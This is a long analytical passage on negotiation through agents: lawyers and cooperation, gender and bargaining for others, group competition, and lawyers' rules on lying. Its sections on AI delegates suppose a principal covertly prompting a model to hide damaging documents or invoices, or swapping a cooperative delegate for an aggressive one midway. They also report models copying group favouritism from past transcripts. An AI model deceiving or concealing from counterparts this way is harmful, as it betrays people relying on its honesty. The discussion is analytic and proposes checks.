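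A law firm can sometimes promise cooperation more credibly than a lawyer who works alone. It outlasts its members' careers and usually has too many clients for any one client to put much pressure on it. It also has a reason to watch its own lawyers, since one lawyer's betrayal can hurt the others. However, a young lawyer who needs to bill more hours to become a partner gains from a needless fight, while the firm bears most of the damage to its reputation.

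### Testing the choice of lawyer

Rachel Croson and Mnookin tested part of this theory in 1997. In *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, 86 Harvard law students each chose an agent to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for them. One agent always cooperated, one always fought, and a third followed a mix of moves the student specified in advance. Over the ten rounds, each student earned $5 if both agents always cooperated and $3 if both always fought. If one agent always fought and the other always cooperated, the first agent's student earned $7 and the second's earned $1.

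Forty students made one final choice. The other 46 could switch, but only if their agent was cooperative and the opposing agent was not.

| | Final choice only | Chance to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the cooperative agent | 17.5% | 76.1% |
| Cooperative moves | 39.0% | 80.4% |

The students in both groups could have hired an agent who was certain to cooperate. Few did so when the other side might exploit that cooperation, but more did when they had the chance to back out.

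The 80.4 per cent figure covers only first choices. Nine students who had chosen a cooperative agent found that it faced a different kind of agent, and all nine switched, six to the agent that always fought and three to a mixture. After these changes, about 64 per cent of moves were cooperative, still far above 39 per cent.

The experiment shows that clients want cooperative lawyers when they can hire them safely, but it can't show whether real lawyers would stay cooperative, because its agents were fixed rules that nobody could bribe, dismiss or misunderstand.

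### Lawyers who meet again

Johnston and Waldfogel (2002), in *Does Repeat Play Elicit Cooperation?*, studied about 2,000 civil cases filed in a federal court in Pennsylvania in 1994. Opposing clients seldom met in more than one case, but their lawyers often did. Cases between lawyers who faced each other repeatedly ended sooner and were more likely to settle, even after allowing for differences in how fast individual lawyers work. Reputations for cooperation should have this effect, but lawyers might also settle quickly to stay on good terms with each other at their clients' expense. We can't tell from a case's speed whether the terms were good.

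Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *How Eviction Court Governs*, found a similar pattern in 26,259 Philadelphia eviction cases with a named lawyer on each side. Cases ended in an agreed judgment 52.9 per cent of the time when the two lawyers hadn't met in the previous year, and 72.1 per cent of the time when they had met at least six times. But most of this difference seems to come from who the lawyers were and which judges they appeared before, because the effect of particular pairs shrank sharply once the analysis allowed for both. Despite the higher rate of agreement, officials served an order permitting the tenant's physical removal more often in cases between frequent opponents (26.3 per cent) than in cases between lawyers with no recent history (17.8 per cent).

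Familiarity can also make lawyers fight harder. The University of Michigan (2019) reports research by Jose Uribe, Maxim Sytch and Yong Hyun Kim on opposing lawyers who had once worked on the same side. Their cases had a 27 per cent chance of going to trial, compared with 16 to 18 per cent for lawyers with no shared history, and lasted about 30 months longer. A client may doubt the loyalty of a lawyer who used to work with the opposing lawyer, and like a distrusted union negotiator, the lawyer can try to dispel that doubt by being difficult. It may be safer for lawyers to have met as opponents than as colleagues, because they gain a record with each other without giving their clients much reason for suspicion.

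### When hiring a lawyer is the fight

In some disputes, people can choose whether to have a lawyer at all. Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013), in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, examined 814 pay disputes between New Jersey towns and their public safety workers, mainly police, from 1978 to 1995. Each side proposed a pay rise, and an arbitrator had to pick one of the two proposals without compromise. Employers won this often:

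| | Union had no lawyer | Union had a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Employer had no lawyer | 41% | 19% |
| Employer had a lawyer | 71% | 45% |

Either side gained a lot by hiring a lawyer, whether or not the other had one. But when both had lawyers, the employer's chance of winning was about the same as when neither did (the difference between 41 and 45 per cent could easily be chance). The union would typically have spent about $5,000 on its lawyer and the employer up to $15,000. Ashenfelter and colleagues estimate that one side's gain from hiring a lawyer was worth the fee even in a bargaining unit of only five to ten employees.

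Both sides had lawyers in 44 per cent of cases in the first six years and 67 per cent in the last six. By the end, each side used them in about 90 per cent of cases. Employers had been slower to start, perhaps because they needed time to learn how much worse they did without a lawyer.

Arbitration of ordinary court claims in Pittsburgh followed the same pattern. Plaintiffs received 60 per cent of what they had claimed when neither side had a lawyer and 65 per cent when both did. A plaintiff who paid a third of the award to a lawyer would have kept 43 per cent of the claim.

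None of these studies assigned lawyers at random, so lawyers who turned away weak cases could look more effective than they were. Ashenfelter and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think it is smaller in pay disputes, where a lawyer can improve a weak case by persuading the client to make a more reasonable offer. Lawyers seem to have done this for employers between 1978 and 1983, when the two sides' proposals were 0.59 percentage points closer if the employer had a lawyer, but there was no such effect later.

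### Why both accounts can be right

Gilson and Mnookin, who knew of an earlier version of the New Jersey study, pointed out that it concerned a different choice. Their model covers disputes in which each side must have a lawyer and chooses which kind, whereas in New Jersey the cooperative choice was to do without one. A cooperative lawyer saves both clients money if he prevents a fight over documents, but in the arbitration cases lawyers mostly competed to influence the arbitrator's decision, and their efforts cancelled out.

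But Gilson and Mnookin also saw a puzzle: if each side could see whether the other had a lawyer, both could start without one and hire one only in response, the same way out that works in their own game. The 2013 article's explanation is that cases ran for months, often with long gaps between hearings, so the side that hired first had expert help for longer, and the other side's response came too late to undo that advantage. This is plausible, but the researchers had no data on when each side hired its lawyer.

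When a union promises not to use a lawyer, no outsider will lose business if the union breaks its word. Instead of relying on reputation, some unions and employers have solved this problem with contracts that send certain grievances to "expedited" arbitration, which usually bans lawyers on both sides.

### An AI delegate with a known record

The cooperative agent in Croson and Mnookin's experiment had no career or future clients. Students relied on it because they knew what it would do. An AI delegate might therefore support cooperation without any stake of its own, if the counterpart could be equally sure of its behaviour.

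In some ways, it is easier to find out whether a model will cooperate than whether a lawyer will. A company can put a model through a thousand mock lawsuits before dealing with it and check how often it hides a damaging document. Copies of a model also share a record, much as members of a law firm do, so a counterpart can learn from negotiations it took no part in. But somebody has to collect the evidence. A divorce lawyer who has been cheated tells his colleagues, but most users of AI delegates don't know each other, so they would need a shared register of complaints.

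The greater difficulty is that the principal can change an AI delegate's behaviour without bribing anyone. Able would have had to offer his lawyer up to $20 to hide a document, but with an AI delegate he can add a sentence to the prompt, and the provider may never find out. The provider's reputation is worth far more than one customer's fee, but it protects Baker only if the provider has trained the model to refuse such orders or blocks them in some other way. Test results are also a poor guide to how the model will behave under instructions the testers never tried. It is unclear how far instructions change a model's usual manner, because *Project Deal* and the study by Imas, Lee and Misra had different results.

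Private instructions also make a model's record harder to interpret. Gilson and Mnookin noticed that a law firm has trouble building a reputation for cooperation if it takes some cases where both sides can gain from cooperating and others where one side can't, because outsiders can't tell whether a fight is due to the firm or the case. Similarly, if an AI delegate hides an invoice, outsiders can't tell whether to blame the model or its principal.

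A new version of a model can make the old record unreliable overnight, as Claude's changes between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 showed. A law firm changes more gradually, as partners retire and younger lawyers replace them. Counterparts would need to know which version they were facing, and someone would have to repeat the tests after each update.

Replacing a delegate is also too easy. A new lawyer might need weeks to learn a case, but a new model can read the file in minutes, so Able could use a cooperative delegate until Baker had disclosed everything and then replace it with a gladiator. A negotiation platform could prevent this by recording each side's model and instructions at the start and blocking changes until both had made their disclosures. It would have to check the instructions without revealing Able's reservation value to Baker, and both sides would have to trust whoever ran it.

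Cooperation of this kind also conflicts with loyalty tests such as Liu's benchmark and PrincipalBench, which penalise a delegate for revealing its principal's secrets. A delegate trained to keep every secret would be a gladiator in the envelope game, but one trained to disclose freely could put its principal at risk in an ordinary sale. Able would have to authorise specific disclosures before the exchange began and give up the right to withdraw permission partway through.

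Even then, he could keep the damaging documents from the delegate. It would disclose everything it had, pass every check on its instructions, and still leave Baker with $15. Clients can hide things from human lawyers too, but an experienced litigator may notice a missing month of correspondence and ask for it. A counterpart can therefore rely more on a delegate's record of openness if the delegate can search the principal's files itself.

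## Bargaining for others and bargaining for oneself

A lawyer may find it easier to demand $50,000 for a client than to ask for money for himself. *When Does Gender Matter in Negotiation?* (Pradel, Bowles and McGinn, 2005) describes Maureen Park, who runs a small portfolio management firm. She had accepted a small cost-of-living raise for herself without question. But when her superiors told her to offer only cost-of-living raises, she persuaded them to give her two best analysts more. Three of her seven subordinates would now earn more than she did.

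Researchers have mostly looked for this pattern in women. The usual explanation is backlash, the dislike or punishment people face when they defy others' expectations of someone like them. On this view, a woman who pushes for a higher salary for herself defies the expectation that women are accommodating, but she looks caring if she does the same for a colleague.

### Two experiments, two patterns

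*Constraints and Triggers* (Bowles, Babcock and McGinn, 2005) reported four studies of gender in negotiation. In the third, executives negotiated the pay of an internal candidate for a management job. Half played the candidate and half the candidate's mentor, and they received no information about what the job usually paid. According to Pradel and colleagues, women who played the mentor got 18 per cent more than women who played the candidate. Men did equally well in both roles, getting about as much as the female candidates.

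In *Negotiating gender roles* (Amanatullah and Morris, 2010), students negotiated a starting salary for themselves or for a friend through five rounds of offers. They thought the employer was another person, but it was a computer program. According to the Program on Negotiation, women bargaining for themselves opened about $7,000 lower than each of the other three groups, while women bargaining for a friend asked for as much as men did. Beforehand, only the women bargaining for themselves expected people to punish them for seeming pushy, and this expectation statistically accounted for their lower requests. Their goals were no lower than the men's, according to Columbia Business School's *Role of Gender in Workplace Negotiations* (2011), so they don't seem to have thought they deserved less.

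Their fear had some basis. The Program on Negotiation cites research by Bowles, Babcock and Lai in which both men and women penalised female job candidates who started salary negotiations. Columbia Business School also mentions experiments by Amanatullah in which observers formed worse impressions of women who bargained for themselves than of men who did.

People often cite the 2005 and 2010 experiments together, but their results differ. In the 2010 experiment, women did worse than everyone else when they bargained for themselves, and representing a friend brought them up to the men's level, as we would expect if representation removes a penalty women face when bargaining for themselves. In the 2005 experiment, women bargaining for themselves did as well as men, and women bargaining for others did better than everyone else. Removing a penalty can't easily explain why they outperformed men,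 who supposedly faced none. Pradel and colleagues suggest instead that responsibility for another person particularly energised the female executives.

In the fourth of the 2005 studies, Bowles and colleagues found that the effect of representation shrank when negotiators had a clearer idea of what they could reasonably get. The gender gap in real salaries followed a similar pattern. In *Untapped Potential in the Study of Negotiation and Gender Inequality in Organizations*, Bowles and McGinn describe data on 525 graduating MBA students. Women accepted salaries 5 per cent lower than men's after adjustments for experience, type of job and other differences. The gap was 10 per cent in industries where students had poor information about normal pay. There was no significant gap in the other industries, which hired 69 per cent of the students.

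### A larger replication

Mazei, Bear and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining gender differences in negotiation*, repeated the 2010 experiment as closely as they could with 517 people at the University of Pennsylvania. Their supplement, *Gender Differences in Negotiation*, gives the average first requests, leaving out participants who failed attention checks or named figures outside a preset range:

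| | For themselves | For a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Women | $54,536 | $53,378 |
| Men | $58,062 | $56,571 |
| Gap | $3,526 | $3,193 |

Women asked for less than men in both roles. Each gap was moderate, at a little under half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely requests varied within a group). Representing a friend narrowed the gap by only $332, with a standard error of $1,463, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from widening it by about $2,500 to narrowing it by about $3,200. Even the top of that range is far below the $7,000 by which representation narrowed the gap in 2010. Both sexes asked for slightly less for a friend than for themselves, though those differences could easily be chance.

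The evidence on backlash was stronger. The researchers asked participants how high a salary they could request before people would think badly of them. Among those bargaining for themselves, women gave an average of $55,832 and men $58,343. This difference in expectations statistically accounted for $1,712 of the gap in requests, or about half. But the researchers did not vary expectations experimentally, and someone who already plans to ask for less might name a lower limit for that reason.

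There are some hints of the original effect. When bargaining for a friend, men asked for more than women in the first round, but this difference disappeared by the fifth. On a separate questionnaire, women reported more fear of backlash than men only if they had bargained for themselves, but they answered it after hearing what the 2010 experiment had found. The gap in requests between men and women did not depend significantly on whom they were bargaining for in any round.

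The men may also have behaved differently from what the backlash account assumes. Men bargaining for themselves hoped for $62,451 on average, while the averages for the other three groups were between $59,000 and $60,000. Perhaps the prospect of their own money made men more ambitious than they were when representing somebody else.

Neither version of the experiment is much like bargaining for a real principal. Participants received a flat fee whatever salary they negotiated, and the friend was imaginary. Of those bargaining for a friend in the replication, 71 didn't picture the friend as having any particular gender, which suggests that some had nobody specific in mind. About half of all participants suspected something about the set-up, but the effect was still absent when they were excluded.

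The expectation of backlash may also differ among women. In an exploratory analysis, Mazei and colleagues found that white and Asian women expected it sooner than men from the same groups. But Black and Hispanic men seemed to expect it sooner than Black and Hispanic women. The Black and Hispanic samples were fairly small, and the analysis combined them, so this pattern needs a separate study.

The replication makes it hard to rely on the 2010 result as a general rule about women. It bears less on the 2005 result, which came from executives in a different task, but the 18 per cent gap now has less support from other research.

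### Asking less often and asking for less

People can lose out by not negotiating or by opening with a low figure. In a study of graduating professional students that Bowles and McGinn cite, 57 per cent of men and 7 per cent of women negotiated their pay. Those who did gained an average of 7.4 per cent over the first offer, and women who negotiated did as well as men who did. If everyone started with the same offer, the difference in how often men and women negotiated would alone make the men's average salary about 3.7 per cent higher.

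Other studies in the same review had different results. A survey of 205 MBA students found that women negotiated as often as men, but men gained 60 per cent more from negotiating. A survey of 301 business undergraduates found no difference in how often men and women negotiated or how much they gained. Ten years of salary records from a technology company also showed no difference in how much male and female candidates raised their first offers.

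Researchers still disagree about whether women ask for higher pay less often than men. A 2018 study by Artz and colleagues seemed to show that women ask as often. Mazei and Hüffmeier dispute this in *Are Women Less Likely to Ask than Men* and suggest that women may ask less partly because they work fewer hours. If so, comparing only men and women who work the same hours would hide part of the difference.

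Better recent evidence that women ask for smaller amounts comes from *Do Women Ask for Less and Give-In More Than Men Do* (Alamaa and Säve-Söderbergh, 2025), in which people negotiated pay for a real laboratory job. Women asked for less and accommodated the employer more. They reached agreement more often, but at lower salaries. A low request isn't always a mistake, because a candidate with no other offer may sensibly give up some pay to secure the job.

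Averaged across different kinds of negotiation, men do somewhat better than women. HRpepper's *Males do (not) always negotiate better than females* calls the difference in earlier meta-analyses relatively small, and notes that a 2015 meta-analysis by Mazei and colleagues extended the evidence from 21 studies to 51, with more than 10,000 participants. But this average is a poor guide to any particular situation. A 2005 review by Kray and Thompson, summarised by Bowles and McGinn, concluded that situations matter more than stable differences between the sexes, and listed bargaining for someone else among the situations in which women matched or outperformed men.

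A representative can help even without asking for more than the principal would, because people bargaining for themselves must first decide whether to negotiate at all, and a representative has already been told to. This effect comes from the role, so it is the same for an agent of either sex or a piece of software.

### Why this differs from accountability

Accountability to constituents can make a representative tougher than she would be when bargaining for herself. Representing someone else could also lead her to ask for more by freeing her from the fear of backlash that would otherwise hold her back. Accountability depends on what the principal will think, and backlash mostly on what the counterpart will think.

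Suppose a woman negotiates a friend's salary, and the friend will never find out what she asked for. If she bargains hard for friends because she is accountable to them, she should ask for less than she would if the friend could find out. If she bargains hard only because she avoids the backlash she would face when asking for herself, she should ask for just as much, since the employer can still see that the money isn't for her.

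Suppose a manager requests a larger budget for her team, and the team will judge her on the result, but the finance director wrongly believes that she wants it for her own bonus. She is still just as accountable to her team, which should make her bargain hard. But she may hold back, because the finance director sees her as a woman asking for herself. An experiment that separately varied what the principal and the counterpart knew could distinguish the two effects. It could also test the explanation of the 2005 result, because a negotiator who is driven only by feeling responsible for somebody should try hard regardless of what the principal or the counterpart knows.

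Representing others may not free a woman to bargain assertively, because her own constituents can also penalise her for it. This might help explain why surveillance affected men and women differently in Carnevale's 1986 research.

### What passes from a principal to an AI delegate

An AI delegate has no social standing of its own to lose, so fear of backlash shouldn't restrain it. But its principal may hold back when she writes its instructions. If she tells it to aim for $54,000 and accept anything over $50,000, it has little reason to find out whether the employer would have paid $60,000.

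*Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) studied how such differences between people affect what their agents achieve. According to Liang and Xu, it kept the model the same and varied the people who wrote the prompts. The agents had no access to their principals' characteristics, yet the principals' gender and personality explained a substantial part of the differences in outcomes. Outcomes often depended more on who wrote the instructions than on the information or code the agents shared.

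Imas and colleagues report that some of the differences ran opposite to those between people who bargain in person. One possible reason is that people write prompts in private. A woman who would hesitate to ask an employer for $60,000 face to face may have no trouble typing the figure. Bargaining through a model also takes a different skill, which Imas and colleagues call "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues what you want. A charming negotiator who relies on reading faces may write poor instructions. People's personal characteristics partly predict how much machine fluency they have.

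Prompting strategy was also a central influence on the results of a much larger test cited by Liang and Xu, a competition organised by Vaccaro and colleagues in which agents with prompts by 286 people held 182,812 negotiations. Asking for an aggressive style made little difference in *Project Deal*, but style is only one part of a prompt.

If a principal asks for less because she doesn't know what is normal, the delegate could correct this by looking up what similar jobs pay before she sets her figures. The MBA data suggest that such information matters a good deal. But if she asks for less because she will have to work with the employer for years, the delegate should respect her choice.

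A delegate might also treat men and women differently because of what it learned in training. The experiment by Imas and colleagues can't detect this, because their agents didn't know whom they represented, whereas a delegate that has read someone's CV usually does. A developer could test for it by giving a model the same CV and instructions many times, changing only the name, and comparing the salaries it recommends.

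If the model recommended less for women, it might be reproducing the lower salaries in its training text, or adjusting for the backlash women could face. Adding to the prompt that the employer won't learn the candidate's gender would help separate these explanations. The recommendation should then rise if it was lowered to avoid backlash, but not if it was copied from past salaries. In either case, a woman could lose money without knowing that a man would have received different advice.

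Counterparts can also penalise the delegate. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players presented as AI earned less than players presented as human, even when the others were told that the AI was acting for a person. The gap was larger in groups with a human majority, and playing ten rounds with the same partners did little to change it. Real AI agents may bargain differently from the players labelled as AI. But a woman who uses a delegate to avoid backlash could still lose money because of prejudice against the delegate. The employer may also regard the delegate's demands as her own, since she wrote the instructions, and hold them against her after she starts the job.

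## Why representatives of groups compete more than individuals

Groups tend to treat each other more harshly than individuals do, a difference psychologists call the discontinuity effect. Union officials and diplomats represent groups, whereas a woman who negotiates a friend's salary represents one person.

They have studied it mostly with the prisoner's dilemma, the kind of game in which Able and Baker were caught. In the standard version that Wildschut and Insko (2025), in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, used, you would earn the following credits:

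| | Other side cooperates | Other side competes |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 60 | 20 |
| You compete | 80 | 40 |

Students played once, either as individuals or as members of a group of about ten that faced another group. Group members voted privately without talking, and each member would earn the amount in the table. In this game, 43 per cent of individuals and 69 per cent of group members chose to compete. When the results include games in which one side had more power, the figures are 63 and 74 per cent.

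*Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) combined 130 comparisons and found that groups were generally more competitive than individuals. The gap was larger when the two sides' interests conflicted severely, when participants could talk freely, and when group members made one decision together instead of deciding separately. It was smaller when the experimenter made the opponent reciprocate the participants' choices, perhaps because exploiting such an opponent soon backfires.

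It is less clear how far the effect extends to bargaining. In *When groups are more competitive than individuals*, Schopler, Insko and colleagues (2001) found it when students traded folded paper figures, a task without a payoff table. But they saw no reason to expect it when two sides divide a fixed amount, since no choice benefits both. A 2010 experiment by Loschelder and Trötschel nevertheless found it in distributive bargaining over several issues. The laboratory game most closely resembles negotiations in which both sides gain from openness but either can gain more by exploiting the other's openness, as in Gilson and Mnookin's exchange of envelopes.

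### Fear and greed

A side may compete out of fear, because if the other side competes, cooperating would earn it 20 credits instead of 40. It may also compete out of greed, because if the other side cooperates, competing would earn it 80 instead of 60. Researchers can separate these motives by changing the size of each side. A person who faces a group alone has a group to fear but no group of her own to make her greedier. The reverse is true for a group that faces one person.

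*Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments that paired individuals with groups. Individuals facing a group and groups facing an individual both competed more than individuals facing each other, but less than groups facing each other. Distrust of groups therefore seems to make people more competitive even when they act alone, and belonging to a group seems to do so even when the opponent is a single person.

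Mifune and colleagues then tested the effect of fear without greed. Each participant had 500 yen and could press a button that cost the attacker 100 yen and the other side 400 yen per person. If both sides pressed, only the faster attack counted. Nobody could profit by attacking, so the main reason to attack was fear that the other side would do so first. About 40 per cent of individuals attacked another individual, and groups of three attacked other groups at almost the same rate. Individuals were no more likely to attack a group than another person. Fear of groups may therefore matter mainly when there is also something to gain by competing. However, groups attacked lone individuals about twice as often, possibly because a group had more to lose in total from an attack.

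### Pressure from inside the group

Group members can also encourage each other to be selfish. In a 2002 experiment by Morgan and Tindale, people made their own choices in a prisoner's dilemma and then discussed a joint choice in groups of three. When two of the three had wanted to compete, the group competed 91 per cent of the time, but when two had wanted to cooperate, it cooperated only 48 per cent of the time.

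This asymmetry can make groups more competitive than their members. Suppose 40 per cent of people privately want to compete, and groups are formed at random. If every group followed its majority, about 35 per cent of groups would compete. With Morgan and Tindale's figures, about 55 per cent would, assuming that unanimous groups do what their members wanted.

Another explanation is that group members can avoid responsibility for a selfish choice because outsiders don't know who made it. Mifune and colleagues cite 1995 work by Schopler and others that linked the discontinuity effect to this anonymity. But if anonymity were the whole explanation, hiding people's choices from their own group should also make them more competitive.

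The opposite happened in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (2015), an experiment on loyalty to one's own group. Female students in Britain sat in separate cubicles, spoke to an opponent by video for a minute, and then chose whether to compete. Some played for themselves, while others belonged to groups of three that would share their earnings. Half expected to discuss their choice afterwards with the people on their side of the room, who were either their teammates or simply other participants. The percentages who competed were:

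| | Individuals | Group members |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to discuss their choice | 14% | 50% |
| Choice stayed private | 17% | 26% |

The gap in the private condition could easily be due to chance. Group members were more likely than individuals to think the people on their side wanted them to compete, whether or not they expected a discussion. But this belief clearly predicted their behaviour only when they expected one. An earlier experiment also found that group members competed more when they expected to meet their teammates. The new result is that expecting a discussion had no such effect on individuals, so accountability seems to increase competition only when people believe their audience wants it. The evidence is modest because the key interaction was significant in the main analysis (p = .041) but not in an alternative one (p = .085).

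### One person acting for the group

A representative usually faces the counterpart without her group beside her, so mutual encouragement during the talks can't explain why she competes more. In the early 1960s, Blake and Mouton had groups write competing solutions to the same problem and then send representatives to agree on which was better. The representatives tended to defend their own group's solution, and the talks often deadlocked. Blake and Mouton attributed this to loyalty, since a representative who admitted the rival solution was better could look like a traitor.

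Druckman objected that Blake and Mouton's representatives had also prepared with their groups, and that someone who has helped write a proposal may defend it even if they represent no one else. His 1967 experiment varied preparation and representation separately, and only preparation made much difference. But because his representatives didn't answer to anyone, the experiment couldn't rule out that Blake and Mouton's representatives were worried about what their groups would think.

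In *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity*, Pinter, Insko and colleagues (2007) tested how accountability affects group leaders. Leaders who were accountable to their group competed more than unaccountable leaders and more than individuals playing for themselves. Personality also mattered in the second experiment, where guilt-prone leaders competed less when they weren't accountable to their group.

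Guilt can make a representative either gentler or tougher, depending on whom she worries about harming. Wildschut and Insko note that guilt-prone people compete less than others when dealing with another individual, but more in conflicts between groups if something reminds them of their own group's welfare. A guilt-prone union official might therefore feel bad about misleading a manager, but worse about returning to her members with a poor offer. She can also justify selfish behaviour by telling herself that it is for her members.

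### Voters who prefer selfish representatives

Groups can also get tough representatives by choosing them. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) studied this with a game modelled on climate negotiations. Students were put into six "countries" of three, and each country had €120. Over ten rounds, one representative per country decided how much of this to pay into a shared account. If the six countries together paid at least €360, everyone kept a share of what their country had left. If they fell short, they had a 90 per cent chance of losing it all. A fair contribution was €60 per country, but each country would be better off if the others paid more.

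Fifteen sets of six countries played the game three times. The computer chose the first representatives at random, and each country held an election after each of the first two games. The representatives who won re-election after the first game had contributed significantly less than those who lost. After the second game, past contributions no longer made a significant difference, but candidates who promised to pay less than their share were overrepresented among the winners. Students who made selfish pledges gave 71 per cent of their votes to selfish candidates, but those who made fair pledges gave 79 per cent to fair ones.

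Milinski and colleagues describe the selfish players as extortioners. An extortioner contributes less than the others, who are still better off making up the difference. Suppose six people with €40 each need to raise €120, and one always pays half of what the others pay on average. The other five must pay about €21.82 each, while he pays €10.91. They each keep €18.18 and he keeps €29.09. The others may resent this, but if they contribute nothing, the group will miss the target and they will keep only €4 each on average.

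The other representatives gradually accepted this treatment, making up the selfish representatives' shortfall in 4 of the 15 sets of countries in the first game and in 10 by the third. Over all three games, though, representatives contributed less relative to the target than a comparison group who played for themselves.

Extortion works less well when the other side loses little by refusing. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, found that extortioners earned more than each human opponent but less than generous players. People punished the extortioners by refusing to cooperate fully, even though this also cost them money. A house seller who chose an extortionate agent would have a similar problem if the buyers could easily find another house.

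### Is representing a group enough?

Milinski's first game offers some support for the view that representing a group by itself makes people more competitive. The computer picked each country's representative at random, so elections can't explain why representatives contributed significantly less per person than people who played for themselves. Representatives reached the target in 5 of 15 games, compared with 9 of 15 in the comparison group, although that difference could be chance. Milinski and colleagues attribute the lower contributions to a competitive mindset that 2012 research by Reinders Folmer and others found in representatives.

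But the representatives were spending other people's money while those people watched, so they may have competed to please them. The studies that removed accountability found much less competition. Representation made little difference in Druckman's 1967 experiment, and group members in the 2015 experiment were not significantly more competitive than individuals when their choices stayed private. Pinter's unaccountable leaders also competed less than accountable ones.

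Wildschut and Insko's students competed more as group members even though they voted in private, so belonging to a group may have some effect without accountability. But each student cast one vote among about ten and did not represent the others. The evidence suggests that representatives compete mainly because they expect their group to approve, and that joint planning and selection can make them tougher. For example, a union official may have won an election by promising a large pay rise and planned her strategy with a committee, and her members may be waiting to judge the deal. She could be much tougher than someone bargaining for himself, even if representing a group had no effect of its own.

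### AI delegates for firms and states

A counterpart may distrust an AI delegate because of whom it represents. If a couple buying a house learn that it belongs to a property company, they may expect the company's delegate to exploit them, so they may refuse to say when they need to move. They could be more guarded than they would be with a private seller even if the delegate has no competitive motive and is more cooperative than that seller.

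Selection can also affect AI delegates. A company could test ten delegates and keep the one that gets the highest average price on completed sales. If it ignores failed sales, it may pick one that demands too much. The delegate wouldn't need to care about being chosen, just as voters can elect a representative for a selfish streak he already had.

Companies may feel some pressure to select against generosity, because current models can be generous even when it is pointless. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) put language models in a version of the climate game, some of them beside scripted partners whose behaviour made every contribution a loss. These models would have earned the most by contributing nothing, but all of them contributed something, and two kept contributing after the outcome was settled.

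Guilt and loyalty in the human sense are less likely to carry over to AI delegates, but a delegate can still copy loyal behaviour. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, sorted copies of a model into two groups with arbitrary names, had them share out points for ten rounds, and then tested whom they favoured. When GPT-4.1 mini could not keep points for itself, the group label alone led it to give its own side 6.2 points more out of 10. When it could keep them, the label's effect fell to 1.8 points, but the record of the earlier rounds added another 3.8.

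The models seemed to follow the behaviour in that record. When Chen wrote records in which both groups treated everyone equally, the favouritism almost disappeared. When the records showed a model's group favouring the other side, the model did the same. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split points almost evenly after the ordinary rounds, although Astra did show favouritism when Chen gave it a scripted record of polarised groups. Some results also depended on the prompt's wording, and rewriting it in plain prose removed the record's effect on GPT-4.1 mini. A company that gives its delegate transcripts of past negotiations as background could still teach it to treat outsiders as harshly as its staff did.

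No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to directly test whether language models compete more as groups than as individuals. The closest is probably *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025), in which copies of three small models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In one condition, each agent tried to get the highest personal score. In another, agents in teams of three tried to get the highest team score and played only against the other team. In a third, they pursued both goals and played against teammates as well as opponents. Two of the three models cooperated most in the third condition.

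This isn't clear evidence of a reversal of the human effect, because 6 of the 15 matches in the last condition were between teammates, who had an obvious reason to cooperate. The agents also chose their moves separately, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a group has to agree on a move. A closer test would keep the opponents and payoffs the same and change only whether the model played for one person or for a group. It could then let several copies discuss their choice first, to see whether one competitive copy sways two cooperative ones as often as one competitive person did in Morgan and Tindale's groups.

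## Lying for a principal

Suppose the house seller's agent tells the couple that another buyer has offered $316,000, when nobody has. If they believe him and raise their offer, nearly all the extra money goes to the seller, who hasn't lied to anyone. The agent therefore has less to gain from the lie than she would if she were bargaining for herself, but lying may also trouble him less, because he can tell himself that he is doing it for her.

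He could also mislead the couple by bluffing about her limit, saying that she will never go below $315,000 when he knows she would take $300,000. Or he might say nothing about a leak in the roof and let them keep believing the roof is sound.

### What lawyers may say

American lawyers must follow written rules about lying to the other side. Nearly every state bases its rules on a model that the American Bar Association issued in 1983. *Gender and Attorney Negotiation Ethics* (Hinshaw and Alberts, 2012) explains how Rule 4.1 of that model applies to negotiation. The rule forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. A fact is material if a reasonable person would think it important to understanding what each side is exchanging.

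The rule mostly permits bluffing about limits. According to an official comment in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Court Rules*, negotiators don't ordinarily take price estimates, or claims about what settlement a party would accept, as statements of material fact. A lawyer selling the house could therefore claim that his client won't go below $315,000. In a column for the District of Columbia Bar, Todd observes that such statements are less than forthright at best and false at worst.

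The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others*, however, treats a specific, verifiable false claim as going beyond permissible posturing, and gives as examples a wrong cost figure and evidence that doesn't exist. The invented $316,000 offer from a rival buyer seems to be the same kind of claim. The comment relies on what negotiators conventionally expect, so the permission to bluff makes most sense when both sides know the convention, and a couple buying their first home may not.

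Silence is harder to judge. Under the Missouri Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Rules* (1985), which follow the model closely here, a lawyer generally has no duty to volunteer facts to the other side. But he must speak if his silence would help a client commit a crime or fraud, unless confidentiality rules forbid it. Suppose the seller honestly told the couple that the roof was sound, and a builder then found the leak. The couple are now relying on something she knows is false, so she would deceive them by keeping quiet, and her lawyer must not help her do it. According to Carnegie Mellon University, lawyers' rules give no clear direction on when silence becomes misconduct.

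### When a client asks for silence

In 2011, Hinshaw and Alberts published a survey that put a case of this kind to 734 lawyers around Phoenix and St. Louis. The lawyers imagined a client who believed that his former girlfriend had infected him with a fatal virus and wanted her to pay. Just before the settlement talks, he told his lawyer that his test had been wrong and he was healthy. He was still angry because he had quit his job and given up his belongings, and he asked the lawyer not to reveal the news. Lawyers who didn't agree were then given a milder request, to reveal the news only if the other side asked directly. Under the rules, the lawyers should have refused both requests.

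| Client's request | Would agree | Would refuse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't reveal that he is healthy | 19% | 62% | 19% |
| Reveal it only if asked directly | 13% | 64% | 23% |

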